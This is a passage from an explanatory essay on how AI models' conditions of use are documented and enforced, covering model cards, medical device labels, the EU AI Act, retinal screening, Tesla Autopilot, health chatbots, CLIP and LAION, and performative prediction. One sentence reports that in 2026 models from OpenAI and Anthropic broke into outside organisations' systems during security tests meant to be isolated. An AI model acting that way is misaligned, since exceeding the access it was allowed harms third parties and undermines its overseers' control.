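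A model card's accuracy depends on how careful and honest its author is. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest outside audits as a supplement.

### What developers put in their cards

Most public model cards are on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined all 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. About 43% had a card, and these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect each card's sections, and found one on training in 74% of the cards and one on limitations in 17%. Only 8.1% of the filled-in sections on uses covered improper or out-of-scope uses.

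Model cards have since become more common. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) found that 66% of about three million models had one in September 2026. But the study only checked whether the file existed, and many cards are short. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) found cards for 993 of 1,000 popular models. Of the 926 in English, only 231 had at least 1,000 words of description.

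Three newer studies examined what the cards contain. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran a program over 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) covers 100 cards from a range of model types, and *Learning From the Best* (2026) covers 18 cards for very popular models.

| Study | Sample | What it counted | Share |
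|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards | A section on limitations | 17% |
| Liang and colleagues | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models | A section on limitations | 39% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models | Technical limitations | 17% |
| *AI Transparency Atlas* | 100 cards | Out-of-scope uses | About 60% |
| *Learning From the Best* | 18 popular cards | Any content on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse | 67% |

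The two large counts are almost four years apart and give nearly the same figure, which suggests no improvement, but their samples and methods differ too much to rule it out. Erfan and colleagues' program also found no statement of intended use in any of the 97,940 models. That can't be right, because other researchers have read such statements on Hugging Face, and the program may have missed some limitations too. The higher figures come from small samples, two of which contain only popular models. Someone who downloads one of the millions of available models will probably find some account of its limits only if the model is famous.

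Developers could fix part of this quickly. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending an average of 40 minutes on each. Liang and colleagues report that downloads of these models then rose moderately compared with similar models. But 40 minutes is only enough time to collect what people already know about a model, not to test it on new groups or new kinds of input.

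The same limit applies to cards written by a language model. Toma and colleagues had one write cards for 48 well-documented models, using the models' research papers and files, and compared them with the original cards. Just over half of the new cards were entirely correct, and most of the others had only minor errors. The new cards differed more from the originals in sections that require interpretation, such as caveats and recommendations, where a user would look for the model's limits.

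### Limits that nobody can apply

Even when a card lists limits, they may be too vague to use. In *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024) searched 2,347 documents from Hugging Face and the software-sharing site GitHub for keywords to find those that discussed ethics, removed near-duplicates and read the remaining 265. About 27% of these named out-of-scope uses and 21% named malicious use or misuse. The shares among all models are probably lower, because the study counted only documents that discuss ethics.

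The model card for Falcon-180B, a large language model, rules out "production use without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation". A company that has done some assessment can't tell from this whether it has done enough. Another model's card tells users to follow the relevant laws of their jurisdiction without naming any. By contrast, the developer of a model that infers personality from text ruled out using it for critical decisions about people in employment, education and legal matters. A personnel manager can apply that rule without knowing anything about the model.

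Gao and colleagues found the same vagueness in the advice on reducing risks. A third of it was general, such as telling developers to take "appropriate" measures. About 22% was more concrete, such as recommendations to filter the model's inputs and outputs.

### Intended-use statements for medical devices

One would expect medical devices to do better, because makers can't legally sell them without a stated purpose. In the European Union, a device needs a CE mark, which shows that it meets the safety rules, and the maker's clinical evidence has to support the intended use. Van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues (2024), in *How AI should be used in radiology*, asked the makers of 203 AI products with a CE mark for their statements of intended use, and checked 139 of these statements for six items that international standards recommend.

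| Item | Statements that include it |
|---|---|
| How the product works and how to use its output | 116 (83%) |
| Part of the body | 115 (83%) |
| Disease or medical purpose | 89 (64%) |
| Intended user | 81 (58%) |
| Patient population | 29 (21%) |
| Setting, such as screening or emergency care | 24 (17%) |

Only 7 of the 139 statements had all six items. One of the others consisted of little more than "artificial intelligence software for prioritization of radiographs and emphasis of abnormalities". Makers most often left out population and setting, the two items a hospital needs to judge whether its patients resemble those in the tests. A product that works well in screening, where few people are ill, may do badly in a clinic where many are.

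Van Leeuwen and colleagues judged that 13 of the 56 statements with a disclaimer conflicted with what the maker claimed. For example, the maker of one chest X-ray product stated that it lists suspected findings and shows where they are, but also that it is not a diagnostic device or an aid in deciding on a patient's care. A doctor would probably use a list of suspected findings for one of those two purposes.

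The count may understate how much makers write down, since an item missing from the statement may appear in the manual. It may also overstate it, because the makers of 46 products never answered and a vague mention of an item counted as much as an exact one. Outsiders can rarely check. According to *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, the intended-use statements of devices sold only in the EU are not public.

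Statements in the United States are easier to find but also have gaps. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* covers 948 statements for devices cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Of these, 565 (60%) gave no patient age. Most of the others used phrases such as "adult patients", which does not make clear whether an 18-year-old counts. The label of LumineticsCore, the retinal system, is unusually clear because it sets a minimum age of 22.

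### What stands behind the label

A maker can write exact conditions only if somebody has tested the device under them. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for such tests of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. They followed the links to registered trials in the FDA's summaries and searched the medical literature.

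The researchers found registered trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices. Twelve of these had posted results, and three had measured an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to live normally. Most of the other trials measured accuracy, as the IDx-DR trial did. An accurate device can still fail to help anyone, for instance if patients who test positive don't get treatment.

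Most of these devices reach the market by a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route does not require a new trial, and the older device may have had little testing, so a series of devices can each reach the market with little evidence.

The trials also left out many kinds of patients. Nearly all excluded children. Five of the 12 trials of heart devices and one of the three in radiology excluded pregnant women. Several trials, particularly in neurology, excluded people who didn't speak English or had a mental impairment. Only 9 of the 34 trials reported results for any subgroup, and none reported them by language.

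The figure of three is probably somewhat too low, because the search could miss a trial that neither the FDA's summary nor the medical literature linked to the device. A device without a registered trial may still have been tested for accuracy on stored data, but makers publish little about those tests. Of 691 devices cleared up to 2023, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found demographic details of the test subjects for 31 (4.5%). If a label gives no age and the maker has published no details of its tests, a doctor with a ten-year-old patient can't tell whether the device works for children or whether anyone tested it on them.

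### What the EU AI Act asks

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, turns some of this documentation into a legal duty. It applies its strictest rules to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses whether people can repay a loan. The main rules on the conditions of use are these:

- The provider, usually the maker, has to supply instructions for use (Article 13). They must give the intended purpose, the accuracy the provider measured, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also give the performance for particular groups of people and the requirements for input data.
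- The provider has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse (Articles 3 and 9). This means use outside the intended purpose that one could expect from ordinary human behaviour. If a company sells software for ranking applicants for warehouse jobs, it should expect some customers to try it on applicants for management jobs.
- The deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work, has to follow the instructions (Article 26). If it controls the input data, it must make sure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. *SMART*, a proposed documentation format for clinical AI, draws on another duty in the same article, which is to monitor the system on the basis of the instructions.
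- Anyone who changes the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties (Article 25). An employer who sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants would have to assess the risks and write the technical documentation as if it had built the system. The original provider has to help with information, unless it has clearly ruled out any conversion into a high-risk system.

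These rules require the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, so vague instructions would leave the deployer with little to follow. The rules also do not apply yet, because the EU recently postponed the high-risk requirements to 2027 and 2028, as Mojica-Hanke and colleagues note. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first applies to uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and the second to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

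### Models sold for almost any purpose

Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have had separate duties to document their models and give usage information to developers who build on them. The European Commission has been able to fine these providers since August 2026. The Act exempts free open-source models from both requirements unless they pose a "systemic risk", a category that covers only a small number of the most capable models. According to Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, the exemption applies only to models that people may use without restriction. A developer who bans certain uses in the licence may therefore lose the exemption and have to write more documentation.

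A label like LumineticsCore's is possible because the system has one task. Its maker could test it on one disease, in one kind of patient, with one camera, and then write down those conditions. The developer of a language model doesn't know whether a customer will use it to draft adverts or summarise patients' records, so the developer can't state an accuracy, a population or a kind of input that holds for every use.

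The developer can write an acceptable use policy, which lists what people may and may not do with the model. Such a policy can ban harmful uses, such as making propaganda or invading someone's privacy, whether or not the model would be good at them. A clinic that wants to summarise referral letters could comply with the whole policy and still not know how often the summaries will be wrong.

Some developers also publish a system card, a longer report on how a model did in tests of its abilities and safety. It contains measurements, but only for the tasks the developer chose. The clinic would still have to test the model on its own letters, and so work out the application conditions itself.

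Acceptable use policies are also uncommon, at least for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded in January 2026. All but two had a model card and 75% had some safety information, but only 21% had an acceptable use policy. The 21% does not include Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19% of the sample. Alibaba has published a usage policy for them, but neither the cards nor the licences refer to it.

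Chae and colleagues also doubt that many of these policies would hold up in court. About 61% of the 500 models come with a permissive open-source licence, which allows any use and so conflicts with a separate list of banned uses. American courts have been reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to if users had no real notice of them. Some developers, including Meta with its Llama models, avoid these problems by writing the policy into their own licence. They would still have trouble finding out what people do with a downloaded model, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor its use.

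### Exact or flexible wording

Makers who write vaguely may have good reasons. Exact limits exclude some cases that the model would handle well. For example, LumineticsCore would probably work on a patient one day younger than its minimum age of 22. Exact limits can also go out of date, as a list of German road signs did in 2017. And readers may take a long list of banned uses to mean that every other use is fine, although no developer of a general-purpose model can foresee every bad use.

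Exact wording is useful mainly because someone can check whether the conditions are met. *SMART* illustrates this with a model that predicts flare-ups of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease. The model's card limits it to hospital outpatients aged 40 or older who have at least 12 months of records and a confirmed diagnosis, identified by a code from a standard medical vocabulary. It rules out using the model to diagnose COPD, tell it apart from asthma or grade its severity. A clerk with no medical training could check whether a patient meets the criteria, and so could a program with access to the records. A vaguer condition, such as "suitable for appropriate patients with lung disease", would leave each user to decide which patients qualify.

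Vague wording also makes it easy to shift responsibility. Of the 1,012 model cards on Hugging Face that refer to the AI Act, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues classed 955 as making statements about compliance or responsibility. These statements are often only a sentence or two long, and they tend to cover who is responsible for complying with the Act rather than how to comply. A developer can write such a statement without testing anything, but one who gives an exact limit may be asked for evidence.

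Exact wording is better for conditions that the maker has tested and the user can look up, such as age, diagnosis, camera or length of text. It can mislead if no evidence supports the numbers, because a limit of "40 or older" looks like the result of a test even if someone simply picked it.

No list of purposes can be complete, so it helps to give the reason for a limit along with the limit. The smile detector's card includes such a reason, which is that the labels record how a face looks and not what the person feels. A shop owner who wants to measure customer satisfaction won't find that use on the card, but can work out from the reason that the program would count a polite smile as a satisfied customer.

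## Do the conditions hold in everyday use?

Someone has to make sure that a model's conditions hold while it is in use. The maker can do part of this with a gate but often leaves the rest to the user, who may not know the conditions or may have reasons to ignore them. Specialists can fail at this too. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests that should have been isolated from them, according to a July report by Anadolu Agency and an August report by METR, a group that evaluates AI models.

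### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists when Google began testing its system for detecting diabetic retinopathy there. In the existing process, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. According to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020), the new system could in principle give a result in under ten minutes with accuracy above 90%.

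That accuracy depended on good photographs. Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and added a check that rejected any image below a set quality, so nurses had to supply images that would pass. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses in eleven clinics. They found a conflict between the image quality the system required and what clinics with few resources could deliver.

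Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. In the IDx-DR trial, the gate withheld a result from about 4% of patients, though that was a different system and the percentage is of patients, not images.

Patients whose images the system refused had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or couldn't easily leave work. Nurses lost time retaking or editing images, and were frustrated at having to refer patients whose eyes looked healthy to them. Slow internet connections caused further delays because the system sent images to distant servers for grading. One nurse said her clinic had managed only ten patients in the first two hours of a day. When the system did return a result, nurses could identify a positive case at once and refer the patient sooner.

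The image-quality check worked as designed. Without it, the system would have graded pictures in which a blur or a dark area could hide signs of disease. But each rejection shifted a burden to the patient, which an accuracy figure for accepted images alone doesn't measure.

Google then had eye specialists review refused images together with the patient's medical records, and ended the automatic referral (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This spared some patients an unnecessary journey, but it also used more of the specialists' time, which the system was supposed to save.

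*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), a larger study in the same national programme, confirmed that the model itself worked well. It covered 7,651 patients at nine sites. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while the regional specialists who checked the same images detected 84.8%, and both had a specificity of about 95%. The clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, but this figure combines referrals for disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images, so it doesn't show how many referrals were due to the gate. The study ran alongside the fieldwork, from December 2018 to March 2020, so it can't show whether the new rule for refused images helped.

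Poor photographs remained common after Google's system went into routine use in India. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied a random sample of 4,537 patients from 45 sites, and 596 of them (13%) had no gradable photograph. Among the rest, the system detected 97.0% of the most severe cases, with a specificity of 96.4%.

*Google Research at The Check Up* (Hassidim and Chou, 2026) reports that the model had provided more than one million screenings in India, Thailand and Australia by March 2026. Google also plans to support about a million screenings in Thailand over ten years, at no direct cost to patients.

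### Driver assistance on the wrong roads

The operational design domain of an automated driving function is the set of conditions it is designed for, such as certain road types, speeds and weather. Tesla's Autopilot combined cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps a car in its lane. In the owner's manual, Tesla restricted Autosteer to limited-access highways, which have no cross traffic, and required a fully attentive driver. But drivers could also use it on many other roads where the car could detect the lanes. The software checked attention only indirectly, by measuring whether the driver's hands applied any force to the steering wheel.

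In May 2016 a driver using Autopilot near Williston, Florida, died when his Tesla hit a lorry crossing the highway. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, found that he had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip and that the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. In its 2017 report, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers limit systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for.

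In March 2019 another Tesla driver died in much the same way at Delray Beach, Florida, about ten seconds after he switched on Autopilot. The NTSB listed as a contributing cause Tesla's failure to limit where the system could operate. Tesla maintained that such limits don't apply to a system that a driver supervises, because the driver decides where it is suitable.

Tesla relied on drivers' attention to make up for unsuitable roads, but its software did not reliably secure that attention. The NTSB concluded that Autopilot's design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Tesla would have a good case if drivers always supervised the car, since an attentive driver can brake for a lorry that the software misses.

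A second agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees recalls, reviewed 956 crashes and closed its investigation in April 2024. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part. In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough detail to tell, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before the impact. These counts show that many of the drivers were not supervising the car as the manual required. Determining whether Autopilot made driving more or less dangerous overall would require a comparison with similar trips without it.

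In December 2023, during the investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update. The update made warnings more prominent, added checks for drivers who used Autosteer away from limited-access highways, and suspended the function for those who repeatedly ignored the warnings. It did not confine Autosteer to the roads named in the manual. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was enough, because updated cars had crashed and drivers could reverse part of the change.

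In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury considered who should enforce the conditions. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction where the road ended and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing next to it. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should not have let Autopilot work on such a road. Tesla blamed McGee alone and pointed out that he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control.

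In August 2025 the jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at about $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. One verdict doesn't settle the law, but it shows that a clear warning in the manual may not protect a maker whose software lets people ignore it.

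Tesla stopped offering Autosteer as standard equipment on new cars in the United States in January 2026 and now promotes a more capable product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). This system also works on city streets, so far fewer trips fall outside the roads it was designed for, but the driver still has to pay attention. NHTSA has been investigating it since October 2025 over reports that cars ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road.

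Other carmakers do check which road the car is on. Ford's BlueCruise allows hands-free driving only on highways that Ford has mapped and approved, and a camera tracks the driver's eyes. In early 2024, Ford cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night on highways in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. Limiting the software to approved highways can keep a car away from crossing traffic, but it doesn't ensure that the software will detect a stopped car in the dark.

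### Chatbots as health advisers

OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. In its terms, the company tells users not to treat the answers as a substitute for professional advice. In October 2025 it also published usage policies that forbid using its services for tailored medical advice unless a licensed professional is suitably involved.

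News then spread that ChatGPT had stopped answering health questions. OpenAI's head of health AI denied this, saying the model's behaviour had not changed. Keeping to the condition is therefore up to the user, because ChatGPT answers either way. Medical disclaimers have also become rarer. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma et al., 2025) found them in about 26% of language models' answers in 2022 and about 1% in 2025.

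In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 members of the public in Britain written descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, most often a search engine.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
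|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a language model | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |

The control group was better than the chatbot users at naming a relevant condition and about as good at choosing the level of care. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* attributes the poor results to how the volunteers prompted the chatbots. Many left out important details. The chatbots also contributed by mixing good suggestions with bad ones, and small differences in wording could change their advice. When two volunteers described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

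The 94.9% figure is accurate when the model receives a complete description and its own answer is scored, but in everyday use, a person without medical training decides what to tell the model and which of its suggestions to believe. Bean and colleagues also replaced the volunteers with a second language model that played the patient. These simulated patients did better than the real people, so a developer who tested only with them would have overestimated the benefit.

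The three models in the experiment date from 2024, and newer ones have more medical knowledge. But *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) found that a recent product can still give unsafe advice when given a complete description. The study tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, on 60 cases written by doctors, each in 16 variants. ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but it recommended less urgent care than needed in 52% of the emergencies. The cases were deliberately demanding and no real patients took part, so the 52% is not an estimate of how often users get such advice.

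Language models have done better when clinicians use them. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports on 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. It was based on GPT-4o, one of the three models in the British experiment. Reviewers found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in those clinicians' visits. OpenAI staff were among the researchers, and the study did not establish that patients recovered more often. Still, these clinicians could supply the relevant facts and reject a bad suggestion, which the British volunteers often could not.

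OpenAI has responded to the demand mainly by building a product to meet it. ChatGPT Health lets users connect their medical records and fitness apps, which may fill in some of the details people forget to mention. The company still describes it as a support for medical care that is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but a user with chest pain who asks whether to go to hospital is asking for something very close to a diagnosis.

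### A research model that filtered a data set

In January 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits a picture. It turns each of them into a list of numbers and computes the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they point in exactly the same direction. In CLIP's model card, OpenAI put every deployed use, commercial or not, out of scope. It also advised against undeployed uses, such as image search, unless someone had first tested CLIP thoroughly for that task with a fixed list of categories.

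Anyone could download CLIP, so it was up to each user to respect these limits. LAION, a German non-profit, wanted an open alternative to the undisclosed dataset of images and captions that OpenAI had used to train CLIP. It gathered images and their captions from a public archive of web pages and used CLIP to score how similar each image was to its caption, dropping every pair that scored below 0.3. It published the result in 2021 as LAION-400M, a dataset of about 414 million pairs.

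This was arguably research and not deployment, but it still did not meet the card's narrower rule, because captions from the web can be about anything, so no fixed list of categories covers them.

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) examined the resulting data set in *Multimodal datasets*. When they typed harmless words such as "Aunty" or "Latina" into a search page for the data set, they got pornographic pictures, including some of rape. The search page also relied on CLIP, which could have distorted the results, so they searched the captions and web addresses directly. They selected pairs whose captions contained a given word and counted how many also contained a term from a short list, such as "porn", "hot" or "adult". LAION had used CLIP to label how likely each image was to be explicit, and the last column below shows how often that label was "unlikely".

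| Word in the caption | Pairs | With a listed term | Of those, labelled "unlikely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 11,782 (34%) | 9,327 (79%) |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16%) | 1,623 (59%) |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28%) | 4,013 (38%) |

These counts probably overstate the problem. "Adult" can describe the size of a costume, and a text search for "hot" may also match "photo" and "hotel", so some of the "unlikely" labels were surely right. Birhane and colleagues say that a proper filter would need much more sophisticated methods. But the pictures they found through the search page leave little doubt that the data set contained far worse material than users would expect.

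CLIP's similarity score could not have kept this material out, because it measures how well the text fits the picture, and a pornographic picture with an accurate caption passes. LAION needed a separate check on the content, and the one it used also relied on CLIP.

In 2022 LAION published a much larger collection, LAION-5B, again using CLIP as a filter. OpenAI had set a limit on CLIP's use, and LAION advised people not to build finished products on the collection, but developers still trained the popular image generator Stable Diffusion on part of it.

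In December 2023, researchers at Stanford reported that LAION-5B contained links to images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the collection and in August 2024 published a version with 2,236 links removed. It identified these links using child-protection organisations' lists of known material, which are much better suited to the task than CLIP.

### Professionals' views of off-label use

Smith and Ives (2025), in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, asked 42 people in a British pilot survey to rate possible rules for health professionals. Twenty-eight rated it essential to use an AI system only for the purpose it was designed for, eight rated it important, and one rated it unimportant. Many people would still allow doctors to use AI off-label, as doctors often do with medicines when they prescribe them for a purpose that regulators have not approved.

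The written comments were more divided than the ratings. Some respondents feared that the rule would stifle innovation, and one cited diabetes medicines that doctors prescribe for weight loss. Another suggested requiring ethical approval for off-label uses. Supporters argued that the designed use is the one most likely to have been tested.

The survey is weak evidence about the professions as a whole, because only 13 of the 42 respondents were health professionals and Smith and Ives recruited partly through social media. It does show a problem with the comparison to medicines, since a doctor who prescribes off label can often consult trials of the new use, but there may be no such trials for a model. Several respondents doubted that clinicians could judge a model's limits for themselves. One also warned that less experienced staff may make decisions beyond their competence by using a system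 that regulators approved to assist people working within theirs.

Some respondents noted that a model may become unsafe even in its designed use, because patients and surroundings change. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* draws the same lesson from the retinal system and recommends monitoring a model's performance after launch. Smith and Ives plan to add a rule that clinicians should consider such changes when deciding whether a model suits a patient.

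### When use changes the outcome

Using the model causes some of these changes. If a doctor gives more treatment because the predicted risk is high, the treatment changes the outcome. The relation between a patient's data and the outcome, P(Y | X), is then no longer the one the developers fitted.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a case in which using a model outside its intended conditions could have been fatal. Models trained on hospital records predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. The pattern was real, because hospitals had treated asthma patients as emergencies and often sent them straight to intensive care. But if a hospital had used the prediction to send these patients home, it would have removed the treatment that kept their risk low.

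*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the general problem its name. The paper lets the distribution Q of cases in use depend on the model f, whereas Q is usually assumed to be independent of the model. The error that matters is then the error under Q(f), the distribution of cases once people act on f. Retraining on new cases changes f, which changes Q(f) again. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the distribution that its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

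As an illustration, suppose that 30% of a hospital's surgical patients have complications when nobody uses a model. Once there is a model, staff take more care the higher the predicted rate, and the actual rate becomes

actual rate = 30 − 0.5 × predicted rate (both in percent).

The hospital retrains the model after each year of use, so each prediction equals the previous year's actual rate.

| Year of use | Predicted | Actual |
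|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | 22.5% |
| 3 | 22.5% | 18.8% |
| 4 | 18.8% | 20.6% |
| Eventually | 20% | 20% |

The gap between the predictions and the stable value of 20% halves every year. If staff responded by more than one percentage point for each point predicted, the predictions would swing further from 20% each year. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let ε be how strongly the distribution responds to a change in the model, β a limit on how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and γ the least amount by which the loss curves upwards. Repeated retraining settles on a single stable model whenever ε < γ/β. In the example, with half the squared error as the loss, β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.5, so the condition holds.

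An accurate prediction does not always lead to the best outcome. The stable model predicts the right complication rate, but patients did better in the first year, when the model was wrong by 15 percentage points and only 15% of them had complications.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a harmful model can also keep a good score. Its main example is radiotherapy for cancer. Suppose doctors have been treating everyone, and patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner on average. A model trained on these patients learns to predict short survival for fast-growing tumours. Doctors then decide to spare patients with such tumours a burdensome treatment that seems to offer them little. But fast-growing tumours may respond particularly well to radiation, in which case withholding it harms those patients.

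With made-up numbers for 100 patients in each group, the result could look like this.

| | Before the model: everyone gets treatment | After: only slow-growing tumours get treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.71 | 0.85 |

Thirty more patients die, yet the model's AUROC rises because the decision has made the difference between the two groups larger. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would conclude that the model had improved.

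A calibration check, which compares predicted probabilities with actual outcomes, would reveal a change, because the model predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 10% of those patients survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after its introduction, it has not changed the outcomes it predicts, and so has been no use for treatment decisions. But poor calibration doesn't show whether the change was good or bad. In the surgical example, the first year's prediction was too high because staff had prevented half of the complications.

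To find out, the hospital has to compare patients whose doctors use the model with similar patients whose doctors don't, ideally by assigning patients to the two groups at random. In such a trial of the radiotherapy example, 90 of 200 patients would survive with the model and 120 of 200 without it.

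## Can a program check whether a case lies inside the conditions?

A program can easily check whether a case meets some of a model's conditions, such as limits on a patient's age or a text's length. Checking that a new input resembles the training data is harder, because someone first has to decide which differences matter and how large they can be.

### Boundaries around known molecules

Chemists have long faced this problem with models that predict a property of a molecule, such as its toxicity, from its structure. Under OECD guidance, such a model needs a clearly defined applicability domain before regulators can rely on it. This domain is the region of inputs where chemists consider the model's predictions reliable.

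Chemists have not settled on one way to draw this region. Suppose a chemist describes each molecule by its weight and by how readily it dissolves in fat, and these two properties rise together in the training data. The usual methods then work as follows:

- A range check accepts any molecule whose weight and solubility both lie between the lowest and highest training values. It would accept a heavy molecule that hardly dissolves in fat, although no training molecule was like that.
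- The convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains all the training molecules. It would exclude this heavy molecule, but it also covers any gap in the middle of the data.
- A distance method measures how far the new molecule is from the training molecules or from their centre. A common version for linear models is the leverage, h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x, where x lists the new molecule's properties and each row of X lists those of one training molecule.
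- A density method estimates how closely the training molecules crowd around the new one. It can detect gaps, and a single odd training molecule has little effect on it.

Range checks also get stricter as the number of properties grows. With 1,000 training molecules and 100 unrelated properties, about 18% of new molecules from the same source would fall outside the training range on at least one property.

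### The area of applicability of a map

Environmental scientists often train a model on measurements from a limited number of places and then use it to map a continent or the whole world. One global map of soil nematodes (tiny worms) covers central Africa and north-east Asia, although none of the training data came from either region.

Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, propose drawing an "area of applicability" on such maps. This is the area where the model's average error should match its error in cross-validation. In cross-validation, researchers divide the training data into parts called folds and predict each fold with a model trained on the others. The method has five steps:

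1. For each predictor, such as rainfall, subtract the training mean and divide by the training standard deviation.
2. Multiply each predictor by its importance in the model, for instance the rise in error when someone shuffles that predictor's values.
3. For a new place k, compute the distance d_k to the most similar training place. This is a distance between the weighted predictors, not a distance on the ground.
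4. Divide it by d̄, the average distance between all pairs of training places. The result is the dissimilarity index, DI = d_k / d̄.
5. Compute the same index for each training place, using only training places from other folds, and take the 95th percentile as the threshold. A new place with a higher index is outside the area.

The weights can change whether a place counts as inside the conditions. Suppose rainfall has a weight of 3, altitude has a weight of 1, and d̄ is 5. Place A differs from the nearest training place by 0.5 standard deviations in rainfall and 2 in altitude, so its distance is √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5. Dividing by d̄ gives an index of 0.5. Place B differs by 2 in rainfall and 0.5 in altitude, so its distance is about 6 and its index is 1.2. Without the weights, the two places would be equally dissimilar. With a threshold of 0.59, the value in Meyer and Pebesma's example, only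 place A is inside.

Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 simulated mapping tasks in Europe, for which they knew the true values everywhere. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on 25 to 100 places per task. Inside the area of applicability, the actual error differed from the cross-validation error by 0.002 on average. However, they picked the 95th percentile from six candidates because it made the two errors match closely in these same simulations, so the agreement is partly a result of that choice.

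They also describe one simulation in detail. It had 50 training places and a cross-validation error of 0.08.

| | Whole map | Inside the area | Outside the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error (root mean square) | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Correlation of predictions with the truth | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.16 |

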